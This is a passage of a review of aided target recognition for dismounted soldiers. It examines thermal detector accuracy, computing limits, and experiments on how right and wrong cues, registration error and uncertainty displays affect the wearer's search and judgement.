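Researchers usually report a detector's performance as average precision (AP). They lower the threshold, record the precision at each hit rate, and average the results, so a perfect detector scores 100%. A box normally counts as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box around a man 14 pixels wide fails this test if it is five pixels too far to one side, though a soldier would still find him. AP also combines many thresholds into one figure, so it does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold a soldier would use.

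Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, tested how well a small YOLO network finds people in thermal images from different sources. After training on LLVIP, a set of images from fixed surveillance cameras, it scored 96% on further LLVIP images. On images taken from cars, it scored 11% on the FLIR ADAS set and 18% on a set the researchers had collected around Grenoble. When trained on the Grenoble set instead, with only about a quarter as many images, it scored 77% on LLVIP, 62% on FLIR ADAS and 60% on Grenoble.

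A likely explanation is that the Grenoble images are more varied. They cover all seasons, temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C, and people as little as 10 pixels high, while the people in the surveillance images are generally larger and at a controlled distance. However, the camera, place and viewing distance all change together in these comparisons, so their effects cannot be separated. The thermal-sensor maker Lynred funded the study and employs two of its authors, so an independent repeat would be useful. The test also covers only pedestrians near roads, so it does not show how well the network would work with a camera on a moving head, detect people lying down or behind cover, or identify what they are carrying.

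A change in distance alone can sharply lower a network's score. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell four types of vehicle apart in mid-wave thermal video. It scored 99.6% at the distances used in training, from 1 to 2.5 km, and 37.7% at 3 km. At 3 km, it scored 62% on the tank and 16% on the pickup truck. The 99.6% may overstate the network's ability because the training and test frames seem to have come from the same one-minute videos, making many of them near-copies. Safdar and colleagues did not compare false-alarm rates.

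Most of the evidence on weather comes from simulation. Medeiros and colleagues added artificial fog and snow to the LLVIP images at the highest of five strengths. Their infrared detector fell from 93.7% on clean images to 50.9% in fog and 13.5% in snow. An earlier version of the network, trained only on colour photographs, was worse on clean images (71.2%) but better in fog (59.6%) and snow (33.7%), so the infrared training had made it somewhat less robust. Averaging the weights of the two versions gave 96.1% on clean images, 84.5% in fog and 66.0% in snow, without extra computation. The researchers caution that synthetic effects may not capture extreme weather or the noise of a particular sensor.

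*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight families of publicly available detectors with civilian training worked on imagery from military sites in France and Norway, some of it taken in snow. The imagery is private, so none of the networks could have trained on it. The best scored 29.3% at finding people and vehicles. On a stricter measure, the best scores were 58.9% for large objects and 8.1% for those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the farmer at 200 metres.

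Some of these errors, such as a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel, matter little to a soldier. But the task was easier than the one in the village, because the researchers had merged tanks, buses and cars into a single class called "vehicle". They note that a person would still have to judge the threat. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the scores for views from the air but lowered them for views from the ground, where the best network fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. The researchers conclude that detectors still need training on military images.

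More images help with familiar objects in new conditions. They do less for objects that belong to none of the network's classes, which researchers call the open-set problem. Some classifiers divide a total of 1 among the classes they have:

score for a class = e^(its raw value) ÷ sum of e^(raw value) over all classes

Suppose the classes are rifle, rocket launcher and radio antenna, and a spade produces raw values of 4, 1 and 1. The formula cannot return "none of these", so the score for "rifle" is 54.6 ÷ 60.0, or 0.91. Designs that score each class separately can return low values for all three, but they aren't guaranteed to. Engineers could add a class for spades, but people in the next village might use hoes, which would still have no class.

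Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, regard this as a current weakness of target recognition for soldiers, because no training set can fully represent a complex and changing environment. They suggest estimating the software's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and using it to withhold a label or to show the wearer how uncertain the label is. One way to estimate it is to train several networks separately and measure how much their scores differ for the same object. But if none of the networks was trained on images of spades, they may all give the same wrong answer.

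### Computing on the body

Running five networks also takes about five times the computing, and a soldier has to carry the computer and its batteries. A worn computer that drew 10 watts continuously would use 720 watt-hours over three days, which would take nearly 5 kg of batteries at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. The computer has to shed its heat without a large fan while worn against a body that is already hot.

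Safdar and colleagues report that their network needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per image, or roughly 490 billion a second at 30 frames a second. It processed 110 frames a second, but on a data-centre processor rated at 250 watts. Doubling the image's width and height would put four times as many pixels on a distant man and roughly quadruple the number of operations. Engineers can save power by using smaller networks, storing the weights less precisely, or running the detector on every third frame and letting the tracker fill the gaps. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, smaller networks were generally less accurate. None of these studies, including those on people in thermal images, timed a detector on a soldier-worn computer, so their scores do not show which detectors a squad could run. A language model that takes spoken orders would leave less power for the detector.

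A distant server could run a larger network, but the squad cannot count on reaching one. Uncompressed thermal video at 640 by 512 pixels, 12 bits and 30 frames a second amounts to about 118 megabits a second. Compression reduces this greatly, but it may discard a faint streak that was the only sign of a rifle. The result would also have to return within a fraction of a second to be useful, because the soldier's head moves, and hills, buildings or jamming may cut the link.

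Without a network connection, the squad's software stays the same until the squad returns to base. The team leader can delete the mark on the farmer, but if the detector's weights are fixed, this does not change how it scores the next spade. Engineers would have to collect the recorded images afterwards, label them, retrain the detector and test it again before they could update the headsets.

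## What a target cue does to the wearer's search

When the detector draws a bracket, the wearer can turn straight to that spot and judge whether the software is right, instead of searching the scene until something looks like a threat. Psychologists have studied this change since the 1990s, mostly with students searching for toy blocks or pictures of tanks. They have consistently found that a correct cue saves a lot of time and that people often accept a wrong one. There is weaker evidence that a cue makes people overlook whatever it does not mark.

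### How a cue saves time

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, start from a standard model of visual search. A person inspects objects one after another and stops on reaching the target:

unaided search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time it takes to inspect one and reject it, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because, on average, people find the target after inspecting half of the objects. A cue that is always right leaves only one object to inspect:

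cued search time = a + T

An earlier experiment in the same laboratory gave estimates of 4.6 seconds for a and 0.33 seconds for T. With these values, an unaided search among 48 objects would take about 12.5 seconds and a cued one about 4.9. Doubling the number of objects would add about eight seconds to the unaided search and nothing to the cued one, so cues should help most in cluttered places.

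The wearer spends nearly all of the 4.9 seconds confirming the target and responding. A wearer in a hurry can save much more time only by shortening the confirmation, which is where they would notice a wrong cue.

The model is only a rough guide, because conspicuous objects attract the eye before a one-by-one search begins. A warm man on a cold, open hillside stands out at once in a thermal image, so a bracket around him would save almost no search time. The model fits better when he is crouching among fifty sun-warmed rocks.

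Warden and colleagues tested three kinds of cue on 56 psychology students. Each student wore a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, and sat facing 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks. The objects stood on a shelf, a table and the floor, spread across 180 degrees. Before each search, the student studied a picture of the target for five seconds.

Two of the cues were location cues, which show where the target is. One was a green arrow that kept pointing at the target as the student's head turned, and the other was a small map of the room with a box around the target. The third was an appearance cue, a picture of the target that stayed on the display. Each student also searched without a cue.

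The arrow saved students about 10 seconds compared with searching unaided. That is close to the 9.2 seconds the model predicts if T is 0.40 seconds, the researchers' estimate for this experiment. The map saved less time because students had to translate a view from above into directions in the room. With the picture, students were slower than with no cue, and about 15 seconds slower than with the arrow. They still had to search the room, and they probably took longer to compare each likely object with the picture.

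### When the cue is wrong

For half of the students, every cue was right. The researchers warned the other 28 that cues might be wrong, and gave them a wrong one on two of every 12 searches (17%) with each type of cue. A wrong arrow pointed at a lookalike that differed from the target in two respects, such as colour and shape. The target was not in the room, and the correct response was to select a blue block that stood for "not present".

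These students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. Without a cue, it was about 65%. The map misled students about as often as the arrow did.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Each type of cue was wrong on only two trials per student, or 56 trials in all, so the 13% for the arrow represents about seven correct answers. Warden and colleagues also write that students with the picture correctly answered "not present" on 57% of these trials, rather than 43%. The 43% is probably right, because elsewhere they put the error rate with the picture at about 60%. On either figure, students did much worse with the arrow than with the picture.

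The cause of the arrow errors is harder to determine. Warden and colleagues attribute most of them to automation bias, based on a comparison with unaided searches, in which students were wrong roughly 30% of the time. But most of the unaided searches had a target to find, whereas students given a wrong arrow had to reject a lookalike and conclude that the target was missing. They might often have failed at that without any arrow.

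Memory also played a part. Students using the arrow had to compare the object with an image they had last seen several seconds earlier, while those using the picture could still see it. The picture was never wrong in the way the arrow was, because it still showed the true target, which the researchers had replaced with the lookalike. A real appearance cue from faulty software might show the wrong object.

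The students took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, so they seem to have sensed on some trials that something was off, but they usually selected the lookalike anyway.

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a later experiment, allows a fairer comparison with unaided search. In it, 33 students used the same type of headset to search a wide virtual scene containing 18 objects. This time, when a cue pointed to the wrong object, the true target was still somewhere else in the scene. A wrong cue roughly doubled the error rate, from 25% of searches with no cue to 51%, while a right cue cut it to 3%. Searches took an average of 4.4 seconds with a right cue, 7.0 with a wrong one and 8.6 with none, so students given a wrong cue hesitated, but not for long enough to search the scene properly.

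Warden and colleagues saw their results as part of a wider pattern in which the automation that helps most when it works does the most damage when it fails. The evidence for this pattern is mixed. The best single cue in the 2024 experiment, a line leading the eye to the object, cut search time from 9.1 to 2.9 seconds when it was right, but misled students no more than weaker cues did when it was wrong. Warden then pooled this experiment with two others, for a total of 120 students. Pairs of cues, which had helped more than single cues, also produced slightly more errors when they were wrong.

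### How reliable a cue has to be

The 2023 results give a rough idea of how often a cue must be right to be worth having. If r is the share of cues that are right, then

accuracy with the arrow = 0.89r + 0.13(1 − r)

accuracy with the picture = 0.80r + 0.43(1 − r)

The picture does better than no cue (65%) when r is above about 59%. The arrow does better than no cue when r is above about 68%, and better than the picture when r is above about 77%.

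| Share of cues that are right | Arrow | Picture | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| 65% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| 15% | 24% | 49% | 65% |

The last two rows match the better and the weaker detector in the village where one person in 100 is armed. Both fall short of the 68% needed for the arrow to improve accuracy. A detector whose hit and false-alarm rates look good on a test report could therefore leave its wearer less accurate than they would be without it.

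This calculation assumes that people's accuracy on right cues and on wrong cues would stay the same however often the cues failed. That is doubtful, because people usually rely less on a machine as it becomes less reliable, which would make them better at catching wrong cues but more likely to reject right ones. Even the group whose cues were always right rejected some of them. They scored 92%, although they could have scored 100% by following the arrow and the researchers had told them so.

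The thresholds also depend on the task. The same calculation with Warden's 2024 figures gives a break-even point of about 55% for cues in general. If the correct figure for the picture in 2023 was 57%, the arrow would have to be right 83% of the time to beat it. The students knew what they were looking for on every trial, while a squad may walk for hours without meeting anyone armed.

Some errors are also worse than others. If accepting a wrong cue is ten times as bad as making an error when the cue is right, the arrow is better than the picture only when more than about 97% of cues are right. However, using the picture took about 15 seconds longer, and a soldier under fire may not have that time.

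Following cues also makes the wearer a poor check on the software. The software was wrong on 17% of trials. If the students with the arrow had judged each object as well as they searched unaided, they would have been wrong on 35% of those trials, so both would have been wrong on about 6% of all trials. Instead, both were wrong on about 15%. If a team leader glances at a bracket and radios that she sees an armed man, the squad may mistake her report for independent confirmation of the cue.

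### False alarms and misses

Every error in the 2023 experiment was a false alarm, because the cue always pointed at something, but a detector can also miss things. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of error in an experiment partly funded by the US Army. The researchers analysed results from 140 people, 83 students and 57 paid volunteers recruited online. Participants used an ordinary screen to view still scenes of grassland with trees and buildings, and clicked on every tank they could find, with no time limit. The computer placed a tank symbol above some of the objects.

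The software's errors were all misses for one group, so some tanks had no symbol, and all false alarms for the other, so some houses had a tank symbol above them. Each participant used six versions of the software, which were right 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% of the time, and also did one set of scenes with no symbols.

False alarms did far more harm than the software's misses. People who saw false alarms were more than four times as likely to overlook a tank as people whose software missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a fairly small share of false alarms made them overlook more tanks than they did without symbols, although every tank they overlooked had a correct symbol above it. The group whose software missed tanks never overlooked more tanks than they did without symbols, even when the software marked only a quarter of the tanks.

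The difference makes sense because an unmarked tank leaves the searcher no worse off than without the software, while a marked house takes up attention. The groups also reacted differently to unreliable software. As misses increased, people in one group searched each scene for longer. As false alarms increased, people in the other spent less time on each scene, clicked on more of the false symbols and accepted fewer of the true ones. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the people who saw more false alarms had partly given up.

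Earlier research suggested that frequent false alarms make people ignore a warning system. If false alarms can also make people click on more false marks, a cue's value might fall faster than the break-even formula predicts.

The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect, because the false-alarm group had fewer tanks to find. At the 25% level, that group had nine tanks among 27 marked houses, while the other group had 36 tanks, nine of them marked. People tend to overlook targets that seldom appear, so some of the extra misses in the false-alarm group may have come from the shortage of tanks. At 85% the imbalance is much smaller, with 30 tanks against 36, so the finding that even a few false alarms do harm is more secure than the size of the overall difference.

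People missed more of the distant tanks, especially when there were false alarms, and were more likely to accept a false symbol over a distant house. Software can help most at long range, where people see poorly, but they are also least able to check it there. If the farmer had been standing still at 200 metres, the team leader would have had little to go on except the label.

The two groups gave similar ratings of trust and workload at each level of reliability, although the false-alarm group performed much worse. People in that group even reported less mental fatigue, presumably because they were searching less. A soldier whose display is full of false marks may therefore not notice that she has become worse at finding real threats.

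Monfort and colleagues note that some sensors in development would let soldiers adjust the detector's threshold themselves. A soldier who worries more about missing a gunman than about taking a second look at a farmer will lower the threshold so that the software marks more people. The formula in the previous section would support that choice if a false alarm led only to a second look. But if false alarms also cause soldiers to overlook people the software has correctly marked, they do much more harm, and the best threshold is higher.

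Monfort and colleagues are cautious about how far their results apply. Every tank stood in the open, and each participant met only one kind of error, whereas a real detector makes both kinds. They think people might no longer be able to make up for the software's misses in a harder search.

### Threats without a mark

Even a correct cue can do harm if it causes attentional tunnelling. Psychologists have tested for this by hiding an important object in a scene while a cue points at something else.

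Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested target cueing for the US Army with eight military and eight civilian participants. Each stood in a room whose walls showed 270 degrees of hilly terrain and looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines while monitoring a reading in the display. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed the way and became a reticle, a sighting mark, when the target came into view. The scene occasionally also contained a nuclear device, and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

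The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but also drew their attention away from the device. People detected expected targets better whatever their priority, so telling them that a target was important did not make up for how rarely they saw it. They found the device more often when the symbols were attached to places in the terrain than when they were fixed on the display, which suggests that more lifelike cues do not always cause more tunnelling.

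Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time. By their account, an arrow in a head-mounted display helped the soldiers more than a hand-held display did when the cue was right, and misled them more when it was wrong. The soldiers with the arrow also detected fewer of the uncued high-priority threats.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) also compared a helmet display with a hand-held one. When the display was fairly empty, the helmet version was better for finding cued targets but no better for uncued ones. When the researchers added irrelevant information, people did worse with the helmet display than with the hand-held one, because the symbols cluttered their view of the scene. This disadvantage grew with the amount they had to look through. A helmet display crowded with map symbols,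 names and waypoints could therefore hide a threat even if all its brackets were correct.

More recent evidence for tunnelling is weaker. In each of her three experiments, Warden occasionally added an uncued object that was rarer and more important than the ordinary targets. In the headset experiment, students failed to report it 64.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for ordinary targets. In all three experiments, they missed it slightly more often when the ordinary target was cued, but the difference was not statistically significant even with the results pooled (p = 0.14).

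Tunnelling could still be present, because the important object appeared on only about one trial in six, which makes the estimate imprecise. The pooled data are compatible with anything from one fewer miss to ten more in every hundred appearances. Ten more would matter a lot to a squad, but even that would be small beside the 64.5% miss rate in the headset experiment. Much of what looks like tunnelling may be people's ordinary tendency to overlook rare things, which a cue pointing elsewhere makes somewhat worse.

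In the field, the Fort Benning soldiers who did worse on unheated targets with the fused goggle may have tunnelled on its warm glow, which acted much like a cue. The goggle had other faults, so tunnelling may not explain the whole loss. Warden and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of head-up displays in aircraft, which found that symbols aligned with the outside world made pilots worse at noticing events the display did not show. Tunnelling therefore seems real, but its strength on a patrol is unknown.

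### From the laboratory to a patrol

Soldiers may be harder to mislead than the students in the 2023 experiment. The students had to remember an unfamiliar arrangement of blocks, whereas a soldier already knows what a rifle looks like. Warden and colleagues accept this as a limitation, though they point out that soldiers also have to tell nearly identical vehicles apart. Soldiers can also watch how a person moves, but the toy blocks and tanks stayed still.

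The experiments also left out most of the context the team leader had. Her briefing gave her a reason to doubt the bracket apart from how the man looked, whereas a student had no reason to expect a red block on the shelf rather than a blue one. The results show how well people check an object's appearance, but they are much weaker evidence of how well people would use their understanding of a situation to overrule the software.

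Other differences point the opposite way. The students sat in comfort with nothing at stake, and Monfort's participants could take as long as they liked. A tired soldier looking at a grainy thermal image may have two seconds. Checking cues also takes effort. Soldiers have a much stronger motive to check, but Monfort and colleagues doubt that even highly motivated people can keep it up through a long operation with little enemy contact. After six quiet hours, a soldier may check a bracket less carefully than a student would in a half-hour test.

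Few of the experiments compare soldiers with civilians directly. Yeh and colleagues found that their military participants remembered target locations more accurately than the civilians and were more confident about them. That does not show that they were better at resisting a wrong cue or noticing an unmarked threat, and eight people per group would be too few to settle it. Warden and colleagues used students in 2023 because they could not find enough experienced people for a reliable result.

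They also want experiments in which a working detector produces the errors, because in their own the researchers chose which cues would be wrong. This could change the results in either direction. A real detector tends to repeat its mistakes, so a squad might learn after a few mornings that it mistakes spades for rifles, and start checking that label. But soldiers who had learned to dismiss the rifle label near irrigation channels might also dismiss it when a man there was carrying a rifle.

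## Where a cue must sit and how it can show doubt

In the experiments so far, every cue pointed directly at an object, even when it was the wrong one. On a patrol, the software may correctly detect an armed man but display the bracket over the person beside him. Engineers call the angle between where a cue appears and where its object is the registration error.

### Why a symbol drifts from its object

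To lay a symbol over the real scene, the computer must track which way the wearer's head is pointing. Gyroscopes measure how fast the head turns, and the computer adds up these measurements to estimate the head's direction, so any errors add up too. A gyroscope that reads 0.01 degrees a second too high puts every symbol 0.6 degrees off after a minute. A magnetic compass can correct this drift, but metal and electronics on the soldier's body disturb the compass.

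Engineers at Applied Research Associates worked around the magnetic problem in a soldier-worn display for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by taking bearings from landmarks and mountain skylines. *Testing and evaluation of a wearable augmented reality system* reports that the display placed symbols within 10 milliradians (0.57 degrees) in mountain trials. Gans, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Augmented reality technology for day/night situational awareness for the dismounted Soldier*, describe a system that also uses the sun's position. A squad in a smoky village before dawn has no sun and perhaps no visible skyline, so it could not count on the same accuracy.

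Misalignment between the camera and the display also causes errors. The computer can correct for a fixed difference in where they point, but a knock changes that difference. If the glasses sit on the face and the camera on the helmet, the difference also depends on how each fits. On a frame 14 cm wide, pushing one side forward by 2.5 mm turns the display by about one degree.

Delay makes a symbol trail behind its object when the head turns, as the thermal layer does in a fused goggle. Software can predict the head's movement a few hundredths of a second ahead, but the prediction fails when the head stops abruptly. A fully digital display can keep a bracket on a man by drawing it on the same camera frame in which the detector found him, although the whole view then lags. See-through glasses cannot do this, because the wearer sees the man directly, without delay.

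### From degrees to metres

The same angle covers more ground at longer distances:

sideways error = distance × tan(registration error)

At 500 metres, an error of one degree moves the symbol 8.7 metres (500 × 0.0175). If people are standing in a line five metres apart, the symbol lands closest to someone two places away from the intended person.

| Distance | 1° error | 3° error | 5° error |
|---|---|---|---|
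| 50 m | 0.9 m | 2.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 200 m | 3.5 m | 10.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 500 m | 8.7 m | 26.2 m | 43.7 m |
| 1,000 m | 17.5 m | 52.4 m | 87.5 m |

For the symbol to stay closer to the right person than to a neighbour, the sideways error must be less than half the gap between them. If they are five metres apart and 500 metres away, the error must be less than 0.29 degrees. An error of 10 milliradians, the limit reported for the DARPA display, is one metre for every 100 metres of distance. At 500 metres that is five metres, which would put the symbol exactly over the neighbour.

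In the invented example, an error of one degree would move the bracket 3.5 metres along the wall from the farmer. The team leader might then see a red bracket around bare stones. She could not tell whether the bracket had drifted, the software had misclassified a warm stone as a man, or the camera had detected someone who then ducked behind the wall.

### How far off a cue can be and still help

Researchers at the US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops night-vision sensors, have measured how much registration error slows a search. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 29 soldiers who searched simulated thermal scenes for the one person holding a rifle.

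Each scene showed a line of people curving around the soldier across 60 degrees of flat, empty ground. The soldier sat at a monitor and turned the simulated sensor with a pair of handgrips, switching between a view 8 degrees wide and a zoomed view of 2.7 degrees. Some scenes had no cue. In the others, a symbol appeared above the target or 1, 3 or 5 degrees to one side, and a matching mark on a ring showed which way to turn. The people stood 0.5, 1, 5, 10 or 20 metres apart, at distances the researchers labelled close, intermediate and distant. Judging by the number of people in view, these were about 150, 500 and 1,000 metres. Each soldier did 150 searches of up to 60 seconds each.

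The times below, in seconds, follow from the averages and differences that Graybeal and colleagues report, with all five crowd densities combined.

| Cue | About 150 m | About 500 m | About 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 28.8 | 38.6 |
| Perfect | 10.1 | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| 1° off | 10.3 | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| 3° off | 10.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| 5° off | 10.4 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

The cues remained helpful throughout. Even a symbol almost 90 metres from the target saved about 13 seconds, because it showed the soldier which part of the 60-degree arc to search. A soldier who knows that a cue may be up to five degrees off has at most 10 degrees left to cover. How large an error makes a cue useless should therefore depend on how much ground the soldier would otherwise have to search. If he were watching only a 10-degree sector, a cue that was five degrees off would hardly narrow his search.

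An earlier pilot study fits this reasoning. It used a smaller search area, and at the farthest distance soldiers with cues four degrees off did little better than soldiers with none. *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) mentions that result and reports a larger experiment, in which 18 soldiers searched with cues that were 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees off. Soldiers did better with any of these cues than with none. At the farthest distance, a cue one degree off saved 30.6 seconds and a cue four degrees off saved 23.2. These savings are larger than those reported in 2024, perhaps partly because soldiers had 90 seconds for each search, so the time limit cut short fewer of the slow, unaided searches.

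The results of the two experiments differ somewhat for small errors. At the farthest distance, a one-degree error slowed soldiers by 3.1 seconds in the 2024 experiment, compared with a perfect cue. In the 2019 experiment the difference was 1.0 second, which could have been chance. Larger errors clearly slowed soldiers in both.

In 2024, performance at the farthest distance fell sharply as the symbol's error grew from one degree to three, then hardly changed between three and five. The zoom may explain this, because soldiers needed it to see a rifle at that distance and the zoomed view reached only 1.35 degrees to either side. If they centred the view on a symbol one degree off, the target was still visible, but at three degrees off they had to search for it.

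Cue accuracy mattered more in denser crowds. At the farthest distance, soldiers searching unaided took 29.9 seconds when people stood 20 metres apart and 49.1 seconds when they stood half a metre apart. The same change in spacing added about 5 seconds with a perfect cue, 10 with a cue one degree off, and 14 or 15 with less accurate cues. One degree spans 35 people in the densest crowd at that distance.

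A slow search is less serious than choosing the wrong person. In the 2024 study, soldiers succeeded on 97.9% of searches with cues five degrees off, compared with 88.6% without a cue, and most failures came from running out of time. But the researchers counted any choice within 1.35 degrees of the target as correct. At 1,000 metres that allows 24 metres on either side, so a soldier who chose someone near the target could have been marked correct. The 2019 experiment allowed only half a metre, and at the farthest distance 99.7% of the choices soldiers made in time were still correct. This is good evidence that displaced cues rarely led them to choose the wrong person nearby.

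The task made that mistake easy to avoid, though. Every scene contained exactly one armed person, and nobody else held anything that looked like a weapon, so a soldier who saw an unarmed man under the symbol had good reason to keep looking. On a patrol, the same sight could mean that the cue had drifted from a gunman nearby or that there was no gunman at all. The soldiers were also rested and sitting at a desk, and each cue kept the same error throughout a search instead of shifting as the head moved.

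The accuracy a cue needs depends on its purpose. A cue meant to turn a soldier's head towards a hillside can be off by a few degrees, but one that marks a single person in a group may need to be accurate to a fraction of a degree. When the system cannot achieve that, a wide arc over the whole group would be a more accurate symbol than a tight bracket around one man.

### Boxes and glows

A wide arc would show doubt about position, but doubt about whether someone is a threat needs a different kind of mark. Larkin, Geuss and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory made seven recommendations for designing and testing such a mark in DSIAC Journal (2020).

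They object to the usual hard-edged box because it sorts people into threats and non-threats with nothing in between, and because it can draw attention away from anyone without a box. They propose instead a soft glow around each person the software detects. It would brighten as the estimated threat rises, but gradually, because sudden changes grab attention. The glow alone would show the estimate, because a percentage beside it would give the wearer one more thing to read and remember. They suggest starting with yellow, since a wearer may confuse red with the aiming reticle and green with foliage, and some colour-blind wearers cannot easily tell red from green.

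The other recommendations concern testing. Larkin and colleagues want trials in which a person's status changes, for example when a man draws a hidden weapon, and trials in which the software marks the wrong people and fails to mark some threats.

The same level of glow can mean two different things. A half-bright glow might surround a blurred figure about whom the software has little information, or a clear figure carrying something that resembles both a rifle and a spade. Moving closer might resolve the doubt in one case but not the other. The glow could also be hard to judge in a thermal image, where a warm person already looks bright.

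In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) tested a glow as a visual cue with soldiers. The analysis covered 40 men, who wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded a simulated checkpoint. A virtual soldier appeared 50 or 100 metres away and walked towards them, and they had to shoot him or let him pass. The only clue was his camouflage, a blend of a friendly and an enemy pattern. The correct pattern ranged from 100% of the blend in the clearest version to 51% in the hardest. Participants also had to report any civilian who appeared at a window.

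Each man did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no mark. Neither mark showed whether the soldier was an enemy or how sure the software was, so the experiment tested how the mark looked but did not test ways of showing doubt. The software also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street, so three or four false marks were in view at a time.

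The marks made little difference. Participants were wrong about 6.6% of the soldiers in the clearest camouflage and half of those in the hardest, and the type of mark had no clear effect on either figure. They did not notice the approaching soldier any sooner with a mark. He was 25.0 metres away on average when they decided with the box, compared with 27.3 metres with the glow and 27.7 metres with no mark. They reported 87.5% of the civilians at windows, and neither mark lowered that figure overall.

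The glow had some drawbacks. Participants with the glow reported 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching soldier, compared with 90% of those whose appearance did not depend on where they were looking. They also rated the glow more frustrating than no mark, at 45 points against 36, and several said it hurt their eyes. The researchers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the low resolution of current headsets, and this may have made it flicker. A smoother glow might have done better.

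The lack of benefit is also weaker evidence against cueing than it seems. The approaching soldier could appear in only four places, so participants needed little help finding him. The civilians appeared in only four windows, on about 80% of trials, and moved slightly to attract attention. With so few surprises, the test could easily have missed attentional tunnelling.

### Bars and dots

Two years later, Gardony and colleagues used a similar scene to test ways of displaying doubt. They compared a plain box with two designs that added a threat estimate above it. One was a horizontal bar that filled from 0 ("friendly") to 100 ("enemy"). The other was a row of ten dots, with eight filled for an estimate of 75%. Earlier research had suggested that people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, understand "eight out of ten" better than a percentage.

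Both displays changed ten times a second. The level of the filled part showed the software's best estimate, and the level jumped about more when the estimate was less certain. As the soldier approached, the estimate became more accurate and steadier.

Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed results from 29. They found little evidence that the bar or the dots changed the overall error rate. Participants were wrong about 48% of soldiers in the hardest camouflage, 30% in the intermediate one and 27% in the clearest.

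The most worrying errors occurred when soldiers wore the clearest camouflage and started 75 metres away. With the plain box, 18% of participants' "enemy" answers were wrong, meaning the soldier was friendly, compared with 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. "Friendly" answers were wrong 37 to 39% of the time with all three displays, so the extra "enemy" errors were not offset by more accurate "friendly" answers. When soldiers started 50 metres away, only 5 to 10% of "enemy" answers were wrong across the three displays.

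Gardony and colleagues conclude that people rely more on the software when they cannot see the target well. When shown only the box, participants were cautious about calling someone an enemy, and the threat estimate seems to have removed that caution. The size of the effect is uncertain, with plausible ranges of 6 to 34% for the box and 20 to 47% for the dots. The published range for the bar contains a misprint.

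Haste may have contributed. The researchers had added a points score and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first, which cut the average decision time from 15.7 seconds in 2022 to 3.3 seconds. A man walking briskly covers only five or six metres in that time, so many participants probably decided while he was still far off and the estimate was least accurate. They also had little time to see how much the display jumped. Participants made errors on the clearest camouflage about four times as often as in 2022, which suggests that the rush affected more than their use of the display.

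### Whether showing doubt solves the problem

The 2024 experiment cannot settle this, because the plain box did not indicate whether the man was an enemy. Adding the bar or dots therefore added both a guess and a measure of doubt. A fairer test would compare a label such as "person, armed" with and without its doubt shown. Showing doubt might well reduce the harm done by a confident label, even if giving no estimate would be better still. The false boxes on civilians also had no bar or dots, which made them easy for participants to recognise.

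Research in other fields gives some support for showing doubt. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 study of computer-aided detection, software that marks possible tumours on medical scans, in which displaying the software's confidence reduced attentional tunnelling. But people can misread displays of uncertainty. Larkin and colleagues give the example of hurricane maps, on which a cone widens to show that the storm's future path is less certain, but many people think it shows the storm growing.

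Neither of Gardony's experiments tested the central proposal of 2020, a glow whose brightness shows the estimated threat. The 2022 glow did not show an estimate, and the 2024 experiment put the estimate above a box, an arrangement Larkin and colleagues had advised against. Gardony and colleagues moved it there partly because of the complaints about the glow. The researchers used only yellow marks in 2022 and did not compare gradual changes with sudden ones. Both experiments included false marks on civilians, as Larkin and colleagues had asked, but no approaching soldier changed sides or went unmarked while the software was marking others.

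A display of doubt is also only as reliable as the detector's scores. If the detector confidently mistakes a spade for a rifle, the team leader sees nine filled dots and has less reason to look again than if she saw six. Where few people are armed, a nine-dot "weapon" label would also be wrong far more often than soldiers would expect from the dots. The dots would help most with the mark on the farmer, whose "weapon" score was only 0.61. Six dots would at least show the soldiers who cannot see him that the label is doubtful.

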